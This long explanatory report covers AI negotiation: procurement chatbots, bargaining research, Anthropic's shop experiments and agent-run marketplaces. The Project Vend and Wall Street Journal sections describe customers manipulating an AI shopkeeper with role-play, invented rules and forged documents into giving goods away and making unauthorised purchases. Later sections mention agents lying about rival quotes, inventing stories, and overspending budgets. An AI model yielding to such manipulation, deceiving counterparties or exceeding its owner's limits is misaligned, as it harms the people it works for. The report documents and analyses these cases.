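Paying a supplier early can benefit both sides. Suppose a supplier has invoiced a retailer for $10,000 and would normally wait 45 days for the money. The supplier borrows at 20% a year, while the retailer can borrow at 5%. Immediate payment saves the supplier about $240 in interest and costs the retailer about $60. The discount the supplier gives in return determines how they split the surplus of roughly $180.

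| Discount for payment 45 days early | Supplier's gain | Retailer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $144 | $39 |
| 1.5% | $93 | $89 |
| 2% | $42 | $140 |
| 2.5% | −$10 | $190 |

If the software proposes a 2% discount for early payment, the supplier gains a little by accepting. If the supplier counters with 1.5% and the software agrees, the supplier gets half of the surplus. The supplier can see this only if it works out what early payment is worth to it before the chat starts. A supplier that can borrow at 8% would lose about $100 by accepting the 2% offer, however generous the offer sounds.

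The chatbot's questions matter for the same reason. A supplier that tells the chatbot it is short of cash reveals that it would probably accept a larger discount.

A promise of more business is harder to value. A supplier that keeps $10 of every $100 in sales as profit would keep only $7 after a 3% discount, so it would have to sell about 43% more to earn the same profit. If the retailer offers only a chance of larger orders, the supplier gives the discount now and bears the risk that the orders never come.

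### What the companies report

Estimates of the savings vary. Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand told Kahn in 2021 that large customers such as Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each deal. The 3% average for Walmart also came from Pactum, according to FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Van Hoek and Lacity put Walmart's average savings at 7% to 10%. The higher figures may cover different contracts, since Walmart started with small suppliers in one country and later added mid-sized suppliers and more countries.

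Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* gives more recent averages across its customers, who save 11% when suppliers compete for an order and 5.2% when only one supplier is involved. Competition gives the buyer a better outside option, which would explain the difference, though the two groups of purchases may also differ in other ways. Still, a supplier preparing for one of these chats should probably focus on finding out whether the buyer has other suppliers to choose from.

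The savings can also be much smaller. In a case study published by Pactum, a manufacturer in Western Europe completed more than 11,000 negotiations and saved about $1.2 million. That is about $110 per negotiation and less than 1% of the $131 million in spending the system handled. Few companies would pay an employee to haggle for $110, which helps explain why such suppliers rarely got to negotiate before.

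Use of the software has grown quickly. Startups Magazine's *Pactum secures $54M in Series C funding* reports that spending handled by Pactum's agents rose 489% in what it calls the company's best year so far. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* reports that more than 50 large companies use its software, covering $55 billion of spending. One of them, the industrial group Honeywell, has run over 2,500 negotiations. In July, Procurement Magazine (2026) described Walmart as using Pactum at scale for payment terms and price discounts. The same month, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported that Walmart, Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone were running AI negotiators that make binding contracts. Walmart's 68% agreement rate dates from 2023 and may no longer hold.

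Suppliers mostly seem to like the system. About three-quarters of Walmart's suppliers told the company they preferred the chatbot to a person, and Pactum now advertises 82% from one customer campaign. In the surveys Van Hoek and Lacity cite, 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer and 67% found the system easy to use.

In a 2022 laboratory experiment by Erlei and co-authors, which Fu and colleagues summarise, many people instead preferred a human opponent to an AI, even when the choice cost them money. The results probably differ because few small suppliers had ever had an attentive human buyer to compare the chatbot with. Rand told Kahn that some felt more "heard" than they ever had by the company. The surveys may also have reached mostly suppliers who had just agreed to a deal.

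Not everyone was pleased with the chatbot. Darren Carithers, a Walmart executive, compared it to self-checkout, which some shoppers love and others avoid. A teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management mentions difficulty maintaining supplier relationships once the talks were automated.

Outsiders have had little chance to check any of these results. Even the 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article on Walmart's programme had a Walmart vice president, Michael DeWitt, as a co-author. The buyer's saving is also a poor measure of the supplier's share of the surplus. A supplier that gives up 3% and gets paid six weeks sooner may be better off, while another may have given away a third of its profit for a vague hope of growth.

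### Maersk's traffic lights

Maersk also uses software that hides its target price from the supplier. Its staff agree on the target for each item, based on the market, their needs and their budget. The supplier fills in a blank price sheet and sees a green light if the price is competitive, amber if it is close and red if it is not. The process stays open for a few days, so the supplier can talk to its own suppliers and come back with a lower price.

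A supplier whose first price turns the light green may have asked for too little, and it can't tell by how much. If it starts higher and comes down in small steps, it can find roughly the highest price Maersk counts as competitive. Starting higher is safer when no rival is bidding for the same work.

The light compares the supplier's price only with what Maersk hopes to pay, which may be well below the most it would pay. Van Hoek and Lacity write that Maersk uses the same process when there is only one viable supplier. Maersk's alternatives to a deal may then be very poor, so a red light is weak evidence that it would walk away, and the supplier is in a stronger position than it appears from the screen.

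### When a retailer can exchange only offers

In *Haggling with a bot* (2026), Chen and Huang had people play retailers and negotiate a wholesale price and quantity with language models that played suppliers. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, the results in most versions resembled those of earlier negotiations between people. The exception was when the retailers carried the stock risk and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. The models then got higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the surplus, but Fu and colleagues don't give the size of either increase.

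The risk of unsold stock makes a price harder to judge. Suppose a retailer sells a product for $10 and is equally likely to sell 50 or 100 units. The supplier charges $4 a unit. If the retailer has to buy 100 units in advance, it earns $600 when demand is high and $100 when demand is low, or $350 on average. If it pays only for what it sells, it earns $600 or $300, an average of $450.

In the second arrangement, the retailer could pay about $5.33 a unit and still average $350, so a price of $4 with the stock risk is worth the same to it as $5.33 without. A retailer who overlooks this could accept $5 and feel the price was fair.

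In a conversation, the retailer can explain why it needs a lower price, or ask the supplier to take back unsold goods. A form with only a price box and a quantity box allows neither, so a low offer may look greedy. People using the form also can't read their counterpart. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, describe human negotiators as adjusting their anchors and their pace to exploit informal cues. In TERMS-Bench, friendly messages made even strong models concede too much, but a person limited to the form can't send any.

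These explanations are plausible, but the summary of the experiment doesn't establish any of them. Removing conversation also takes away the model's chance to persuade. The students in Osaka did well as first movers against GPT-5.4 when exchanging only numbers, while the business students could talk freely with GPT-5 and still did worse on price. Conversation probably helps most when a person has something to explain that the form leaves out.

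A retailer that can only fill in a form can still protect itself by ordering less. In the example, ordering only 50 units at $4 guarantees a profit of $300. At any price above $5, ordering 50 units also earns more on average than ordering 100, which gives a supplier that wants to sell 100 a reason to lower its price.

### A chatbot told to bargain hard

In *Brave new procurement deals* (2025), Herold, Heller and colleagues at Maastricht University tested how much the company's instructions matter. People played suppliers, and a customised chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be either competitive or collaborative. They ran two laboratory experiments with business undergraduates and one online experiment with professional negotiators.

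The competitive chatbot won a bigger discount and better payment terms than the collaborative one, and it finished sooner. Suppliers who faced the collaborative chatbot trusted it more, were happier with the result and were more eager to deal with it again. Those who faced the competitive chatbot tended to match its style, using more insistent and intimidating language, but they still ended up with worse terms on average.

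Every buyer in these experiments was a chatbot, so the results can't show whether software gets more out of suppliers than a tough human buyer would. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether people react to AI negotiators as they do to human ones. Unlike a person, an AI agent can keep the same tone through thousands of negotiations.

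Hard bargaining may also work best on people with the weakest alternatives. Vaccaro and Curhan cite an earlier study by Sinaceur and Tiedens, in which showing anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. If that holds for software, a competitive chatbot would gain most from suppliers who could not afford to lose the contract. The lost trust would matter little to the company if it could easily replace them.

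Herold and colleagues also varied whether the supplier sold a non-critical item or a bottleneck item, which a buyer has trouble getting elsewhere. The researchers found no significant evidence that the type of item mattered, although suppliers of bottleneck items should be able to hold out for more. Perhaps the participants did not realise how strong their position was, or the difference was too small for these experiments to detect. Pactum's customers did save less when only one supplier was involved, but those suppliers knew their own markets, while the participants had just read about theirs.

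### Whether people push back less against an algorithm

Shoppers have begun to encounter similar software. Fu and colleagues mention Nibble, a haggling bot that the fashion retailer ASOS uses, and a bargaining agent for sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Such a bot often makes the first offer, so it matters how people respond to a price proposed by a machine.

Shen and Jin found in *Bargaining with algorithms* (2024) that people adjust their counteroffers less against an algorithm, which they assume to be well informed. Their five studies covered purchases from businesses, deals between businesses and sales between consumers.

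A shopper who would offer a salesperson $400 for a $500 camera might offer an algorithm $430. If both negotiations ended halfway between the shopper's offer and the $500 price, the shopper would pay $450 to the salesperson and $465 to the algorithm. Research reviewed in *Optimizing Counteroffers* found that ambitious counteroffers tend to bring better results.

This is some evidence that an AI's first number influences people more than a person's does. First offers in the GLEE games showed a similar pattern, although that pattern had other possible explanations. Shen and Jin's participants responded to imagined negotiations, and the effect may be smaller when people spend their own money.

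Anchoring probably explains only part of the effect. De Haan and Linde's random numbers carried no information, but a shopper who believes that $500 reflects thousands of recent sales has a reason to stay near it. The effect weakened when Shen and Jin cast doubt on the AI's infallibility, which suggests that the shoppers' beliefs caused at least part of it.

Those beliefs may be partly right. A shop's software may well have better market data than its customers do. But it negotiates for the shop, so its opening price for a camera can be higher than what the camera usually sells for. A shopper can check the usual price elsewhere and base a counteroffer on that. Checking matters most for people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, who deferred to algorithms the most.

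*AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a field experiment registered in February 2026, has participants bargain with real sellers on Xianyu while AI gives some of them information and others advice on strategy. It could show which kind of assistance helps buyers more. The products differ in how easy it is to find their usual price. If information helps mainly when that price is hard to find, but strategy advice helps for all the products, buyers who already know the market would still benefit from the AI.

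## Customers who talked an AI shopkeeper into bad deals

Early versions of Pactum's chatbot could not agree to anything outside the buying company's limits. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop with far more freedom, including the power to set prices and give discounts. Customers soon got goods below cost or for free, mostly by asking, arguing and not giving up. Such appeals still sway some newer models, but AI has also become better than expert humans at persuading people in writing.

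### A shop that gave away its profit

The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) ran for about a month in the company's San Francisco office, with employees as its customers. It had a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Claudius could search the web for suppliers and keep notes on the shop's balances, so it was better placed than its customers to know what anything cost.

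The model often failed to use this advantage. According to Anthropic, employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, which many others then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Employees had started ordering metal cubes as a joke, and the model quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its largest loss came from buying a lot of cubes and selling them for less than it paid.

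These customers got prices below the shop's reservation price, which is better than winning a large share of the surplus. Suppose the shop buys a drink for $2 and sells it for $3. A 25% discount lowers the price to $2.25 and leaves a quarter of the profit. A second 25% discount lowers it to about $1.69, and the shop would do better not to sell. Claudius did offer employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

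Some of the lost profit came from Claude's poor shopkeeping rather than the customers' skill. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. Anthropic suspected that Claude was a soft negotiator because training it to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. Similar training might also explain the overgenerous trades that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed in the chip-trading game.

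### What better models and firmer procedures changed

In a second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the shop mostly stopped having losing weeks. It also expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic changed the instructions and tools as well as the model, so it's unclear exactly how much each change helped.

The new inventory system always displayed what the shop had paid for an item, so the model was less likely to sell at a loss by accident. The model could also send payment links and collect the money before it ordered anything. When someone asked for a new product, the model's instructions now told it to research the price and delivery time before answering. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts these required checks among the changes that helped most.

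Anthropic also added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the manager also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop more per item than a discount. It refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. The manager was a weak check on Claudius because both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots.

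The newer models were probably better at finding products and pricing them sensibly, though the tools also helped. Stricter instructions reduced unwise discounts. Employees had also grown tired of asking for deals, so the shop faced less pressure.

Neither change stopped the shop's AI agents from believing what people told them. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for it. Claudius accepted this without evidence and eventually announced that Mihir was the real chief executive. The two agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until another employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

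### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

In November 2025 Anthropic lent the shop to The Wall Street Journal. The columnist Joanna Stern described the result in an article reprinted by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The first version, which again used Claude Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few people could write to it. Stern then opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists.

Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing the model that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then made everything free for what was supposed to be one day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, and it cut all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them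 all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added the manager. The new version refused price cuts and special requests for a while. Long then produced forged documents in which a board of directors suspended the manager's authority and all for-profit sales. The manager questioned the documents at first but eventually accepted them, and everything was free again.

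The newsroom case comes closest to a test of both versions on the same customers. The second version resisted simple requests better, but it could not check whether a document was real. A rule in the checkout software that blocked any price below cost would have stopped both giveaways, however persuasive the customers were. Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company that built the shop, suggested that the model lost track of its goals as messages accumulated. If so, persistence helped customers partly because the added messages made the model lose track of its original instructions.

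Real customers are unlikely to get such results. The journalists were invited to break the system and risked nothing by trying, while forging documents to get free goods from an actual shop would be fraud. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than its public versions. And stories like these leave out most of the failed appeals.

### Pretending to be desperate

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Bianchi, Chia and colleagues had copies of GPT-4 play three bargaining games against each other. When they told one side to fake desperation and beg, its payoff against a standard GPT-4 rose by 20%.

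Another version was told to be cunning and insult its opponent. When dividing $100, it got more than half in 82% of the games that had a winner. But its average payoff was about $49, roughly the same as without the instruction, because some games ended with nothing for either side. For example, a player who got $65 in three-quarters of games and nothing in the rest would also average about $49.

Newer models respond differently to emotion. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested buyers with a fixed emotion on 20 items priced between $50 and $5,000. Sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 gave bigger discounts to sad or fearful buyers. GPT-5-mini hardly reacted to sadness or fear but conceded more to anger and disgust, and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely reacted to any of these emotions. Pleading that works on one company's model may therefore have no effect on another's.

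Long and colleagues also used trial and error to find sequences of emotions that worked well against each seller. These sequences beat a fixed emotion against all three models, including Gemini, but the buyers had practised on the same opponents they faced in the test. A firm that negotiates with the same software every day could practise this way, but a person buying one sofa can't.

*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) reports a larger test with 350 products and five models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. Each model bargained against a copy of itself. In half the talks, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so no deal could benefit both sides. The last column below is a rough calculation that counts failed talks as a discount of zero.

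| Buyer's assigned emotion | Talks that ended in a deal | Average discount in those deals | Average discount over all talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Sad | 6.4% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Fearful | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Angry | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

Fearful buyers got the best prices but closed so few deals that they did worse overall than happy ones. They were also instructed to avoid risky concessions, so many of the failed deals probably came from the buyers' refusals and don't show that sellers were unmoved by fear. Someone who only pretends to be desperate can still accept a good offer, and so might avoid those failures.

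### How warmth can help and cost money

The same trade-off appeared in an MIT competition for AI negotiators. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) asked 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for an agent, and the agents then held 180,098 negotiations. Some were about the price of a chair or table, and others covered several terms of a job or rental contract. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as firmness and pressing one's own interests.

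Warm agents earned more on average over all their negotiations, although MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. In the job and rental negotiations that ended in a deal, however, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they made but more often failed to reach one.

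Both results can be true because an agent's average depends on how often it reaches a deal as well as how many points it earns per deal. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 90% of the time and earns 48 points from each, while a cold one reaches a deal 75% of the time and earns 54. If failed talks earn nothing, the warm agent averages 43.2 points per negotiation and the cold one 40.5.

A good outside option can put the cold agent ahead of the warm one. If each agent can get 30 points elsewhere when the talks fail, the cold agent averages 48 and the warm one 46.2. Warmth is therefore most useful to a party with poor alternatives, which loses more when a negotiation fails.

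The competition did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. Warmth could still have helped, since warm agents asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, and both habits were associated with reaching more deals. Warmth and dominance were separate qualities, so an agent could be friendly and still hold firm on price. Some entrants did well by manipulating the other agent's instructions instead of bargaining.

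In TERMS-Bench, friendly messages led even strong models from 2026 to concede too much. The shop's customers may have benefited from the same tendency, although the model they dealt with had the power to give things away.

### When the AI does the persuading

A company's software can also try to persuade the customer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. In most of the experiments, the persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy issues, which people rated on a 100-point scale.

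Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. They then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Without those limits, its messages averaged 294 words, it replied in under a second, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

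In another experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference had disappeared by the time the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, but that would not help a shopper who had already paid.

None of this was bargaining, since the people had no reservation price to defend. Giving up part of a small bonus is also easier than overpaying for a car. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators might do better than the persuaders they tested. Still, if a customer argues with a shop's software, the software will probably produce more arguments than the customer can, and faster. Asking for short answers and checking one claim at a time may reduce that advantage.

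### How long talk will work

A persuasive model can still be open to persuasion, so customers may be able to win concessions from software that argues better than they do, but only while it has the power to grant them. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a field trial of sales agents in which a general-purpose frontier model made three unauthorised offers and a model trained on sales conversations made none. The counts are small, but they suggest that training can make a model harder to persuade.

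Andon Labs has since opened a full shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). A staff member told Sources, for *What happens when AI runs a store*, that the most consistent thing customers do is try to get a discount. The same article describes newer Claude models as much tougher in Andon's simulations, where they lied to suppliers about rival quotes.

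A company can also tell its software not to give way. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buying agents against a seller instructed to be stubborn. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning closed only 6.6% of deals, while a much smaller model trained specifically to negotiate closed 40%. Persistence alone is therefore unlikely to move a firm seller, but such a seller also misses most of its possible sales to ordinary buyers. A shop that needs those sales has a reason to let its software make some concessions, down to a minimum price that no conversation can change.

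## Sending an AI agent to bargain for you

A customer who can't bargain as well as a shop's software could send her own AI agent to deal with it. The agent doesn't tire or feel awkward about asking for a lower price, and it may bargain as well as the shop's software. Agents have already traded real goods for people, who were mostly happy with the results. But people whose agents used weaker models got worse prices without seeming to notice, and the agents often had little information about what their owners wanted.

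### An office market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which AI agents traded second-hand belongings for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, the prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Their answers went into the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting the employees again.

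Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and the participants didn't learn which it was until they had filled in a survey about all four.

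In that market the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Of the participants asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers from the company that made the agents, so other people may be less keen.

### What the better model was worth

Across the four markets, 161 items sold at least twice, so Anthropic could estimate how the choice of model changed an item's price. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The mean price was $20.05 (median $12), so each difference was about an eighth of the mean.

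The next table combines the two effects by adding them, as the statistical model behind them does.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price compared with two Haiku agents |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | no difference |
| Opus | Haiku | $2.68 higher |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.45 lower |
| Opus | Opus | $0.23 higher |

If both owners move from Haiku to Opus, the price hardly changes. An owner gains from the better model mainly when the other side doesn't have it.

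The gap is larger in the raw averages. Opus sellers received $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. But those deals involved different items, which may explain much of the $5.55 difference. Even the same-item estimates may be too high, because the agents chose their own deals. Anthropic points out that Opus agents may have found better opportunities as well as bargaining harder.

Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users in the mixed markets. Their agents may have found trades that weaker agents missed, which would benefit both sides. They may also have taken trades that Haiku users would otherwise have made. The all-Opus market with real exchanges closed slightly fewer deals than the four-market average of about 196, so there is little sign that better agents increased the total.

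### Whether the owners noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties and each end meant unfair to one of them. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages are weaker evidence of equal fairness than they look, because if the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, bad deals for Haiku buyers and bad deals for Haiku sellers would pull the average in opposite directions.

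Other survey answers also suggest that the difference was hard to see. Owners were slightly more satisfied with deals made by Opus, by about 0.2 points out of 7, which could be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked what they had bought and sold with Opus higher, and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher. This could also be chance. With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a modest preference.

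The average participant took part in five or six deals, so using the weaker model would have cost them only about $14 in total. They probably cared more about whether they liked the things their agent bought.

These participants could at least compare the results of all four markets. An ordinary customer sees only the deal her own agent made and can't tell what a better agent would have achieved. The agent's report may not help, since GPT-4o buyers in Takenami and colleagues' negotiations often reported more satisfaction after paying more.

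### What a higher asking price does

Some of the largest price differences in the office market began with different asking prices. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

In another case, an Opus agent asked $75 for a folding bike that needed repairs. The buyer's agent said in its first message that it had up to $100 to spend, which most people would not reveal. It offered $55, and they settled at $65. A Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

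Both cases look like anchoring. But Opus and Haiku may also differ in how they bargain after the first offer, and Anthropic picked these sales as illustrations.

Participants gave their agents different instructions. One wanted to seem nice to coworkers, while another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more on average, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once the analysis accounted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and could have been chance. Aggressive instructions had no clear effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid.

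So a tough manner seems to have achieved little by itself in this market. The experiment can't show whether the higher asking prices earned the extra $6, because the sellers chose those prices, and people with better things to sell usually ask for more. A good snowboard would sell for more than a bag of ping-pong balls even if asking prices had no effect on buyers. The price comparison also leaves out unsold items, so it can't show how many sales a high asking price lost.

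The opposite conclusion would be just as hasty, because naming a high price is part of bargaining aggressively. If high asking prices raise the final price, an analysis that controls for them leaves out the main way aggressive sellers gain.

The four parallel markets would suit a test of whether a higher asking price is worth the risk of not selling. An experimenter could list the same lamp at $30 in one market and $45 in another, choosing at random which market got the higher price and using the same model in both. The experimenter would then compare the owners' gains, counting an unsold lamp as no gain.

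If asking prices do matter, delegation won't help an owner who asks for too little. In Schaerer and colleagues' study, people with a poor job offer asked for less than people with no offer. A candidate anchored by a poor offer would pass that anchor on to her agent if she gave it the lower figure.

Other research suggests that instructions can matter more than they did here. In the MIT competition that MIT Sloan describes, agents with warmer instructions did better. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected their agents' performance. The difference may be partly because the competition entrants wrote full instructions for an agent, while the office participants mentioned a preferred style in a short interview.

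### What an agent doesn't know about its owner

One participant in the office market ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. His agent had guessed his taste well but had no information about his belongings.

Missing information of this kind was the main problem in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books to each other and haggled over them, aiming to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

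The participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with their agents'. The agents put 61% of the 45 possible pairs in the same order as their owners did, which is about 27 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. That is a good result for a five-minute chat, but an agent this accurate would often have traded away a book for one its owner liked less.

Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about their owners. It then repeated every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the first experiment, an agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did.

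A better model can't make up for priorities that its owner never mentioned. The job candidate who valued working from home at 8 and the start date at 2 could have conceded the date in exchange for working from home, because the employer's priorities were the reverse. An agent that had her priorities backwards would fight the employer over the date, and at best it would win something worth 2 to her and give up something worth 8. She could prevent this by giving the agent a few concrete comparisons, such as how many days at home she would give up to start a month later.

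### Five models and 15,000 negotiations

In December 2026 Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement did not name the models or the winner. The analysis very probably comes from a paper that Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, published in April, because that paper reports a tournament of exactly the same size.

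The five models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, and each of the 25 pairings negotiated the sale of 600 items.

In the tournament, the best model had both the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate, although one might expect holding out for a good price to lose deals. As a seller, it opened far above its costs and then lowered its price enough to close. The weakest buyer conceded a lot and still reached the fewest deals.

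Bergemann and colleagues attribute the first approach's success to price discrimination, which means charging different prices to people who value the same thing differently. To see how a series of offers can do this, suppose the seller in the used-car sale could get $8,000 from her dealer, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $9,000 or $11,000.

| Seller's approach | Chance of a sale | Average gain over the dealer's offer |
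|---|---|---|
| One final price of $9,000 | 100% | $1,000 |
| One final price of $11,000 | 50% | $1,500 |
| Asks $10,800, then $8,900 if he refuses | 100% | $1,850 |

The last row assumes that a buyer with the higher limit accepts $10,800 at once. If he waits, he pays only $8,900, and the seller's average gain drops to $900. The seller's approach therefore depends on early acceptance, and a buyer's agent that concedes too early helps it succeed. A buyer's agent can use the same method in reverse by starting low and raising its offers slowly enough to find the sellers who would accept a low price.

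All five models got negotiating advice in their instructions, but they bargained very differently. This fits the finding from Anthropic's markets that the choice of model matters more than the instructions.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) found something similar when 18 models each ran a simulated online business for a year. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the range over which it could bargain with suppliers, while Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. This share varied by about 20 percentage points between models, but by only 5 between six types of supplier ranging from easy to hard. When the models finished negotiating with honest suppliers, they nearly always reached a deal, so the differences came from the terms. Zhu and colleagues expect matches between models to keep separating strong bargainers from weak ones as the models improve.

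Training can change what an agent is good at without its owner knowing. Bergemann and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models to imitate example negotiations. The models' share of the surplus roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error, with a reward for good results, made them close more deals again but reduced their share of the surplus somewhat. The reward did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal, so the models learned to close deals.

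An agent's owner gains from doubling their share of each deal as long as the number of deals falls by less than half. But a company that charges a fee for each completed deal has a reason to train its agents to close deals even at prices a patient owner would refuse.

### Agents that go over budget

Besides failing to get a bargain, an agent can exceed its owner's budget. Some agents did so in a 2025 study by Pei, Pentland and four co-authors, which simulated consumer markets where unequal agents bought and sold. The study also linked larger models to better bargaining, and Anthropic compares its own price results with it.

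More recent models still differ on this. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested buying agents against a stubborn seller. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning made few deals but never exceeded its budget. A small version of Qwen3, with 4 billion parameters, went over budget in 15% of its negotiations and closed a valid deal in only 0.2%.

An owner can enforce a spending limit without relying on the model to obey it. If the agent pays with a card that holds $400, the seller can't talk it into paying $450, but the agent could still pay $400 for something worth $250.

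### Delegates and advisers

People can also negotiate for themselves and ask an AI for help. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* lists four roles for AI: negotiating for someone, coaching them, supporting their team and mediating between the parties. The same model may be used as a delegate or a coach, but the mistakes a person can make with each are different.

A coach can correct a simple error of reasoning. Some students in Osaka refused 40 points from GPT-5.4 when they had no way of getting more, which a coach could have shown them with one line of arithmetic. The person being coached also knows things that no interview covered, such as that they already own a snowboard, and can use them when they become relevant.

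Coaching may not be enough against a stronger opponent. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, elite debaters still lost to an AI after practising against it. Those debates were about politics, so they are only loosely comparable to bargaining. But a coached person still has to write the messages, keep up with the other side and resist conceding under pressure, whereas an AI agent does all of this for them.

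Delegation has its own drawbacks. Other people may offer an agent less, as they did to players labelled as AI in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment. An agent may also reveal private information or make things up. The buyer's agent in the bicycle sale gave away the budget, and another agent told its counterpart a made-up story about moving into a new home. Anthropic warns that in less friendly markets, people could hide instructions in their messages or trick agents into revealing private information.

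An owner can reduce these risks by checking each message before the agent sends it or by approving the final deal. Anthropic's participants could follow two of the four markets in the chat system, but they couldn't step in or approve deals. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend running agents this way in the real world. An approval step would have stopped the deal for the second snowboard, but the ruby's owner would still have had to check what similar stones sell for to know that $35 was low.

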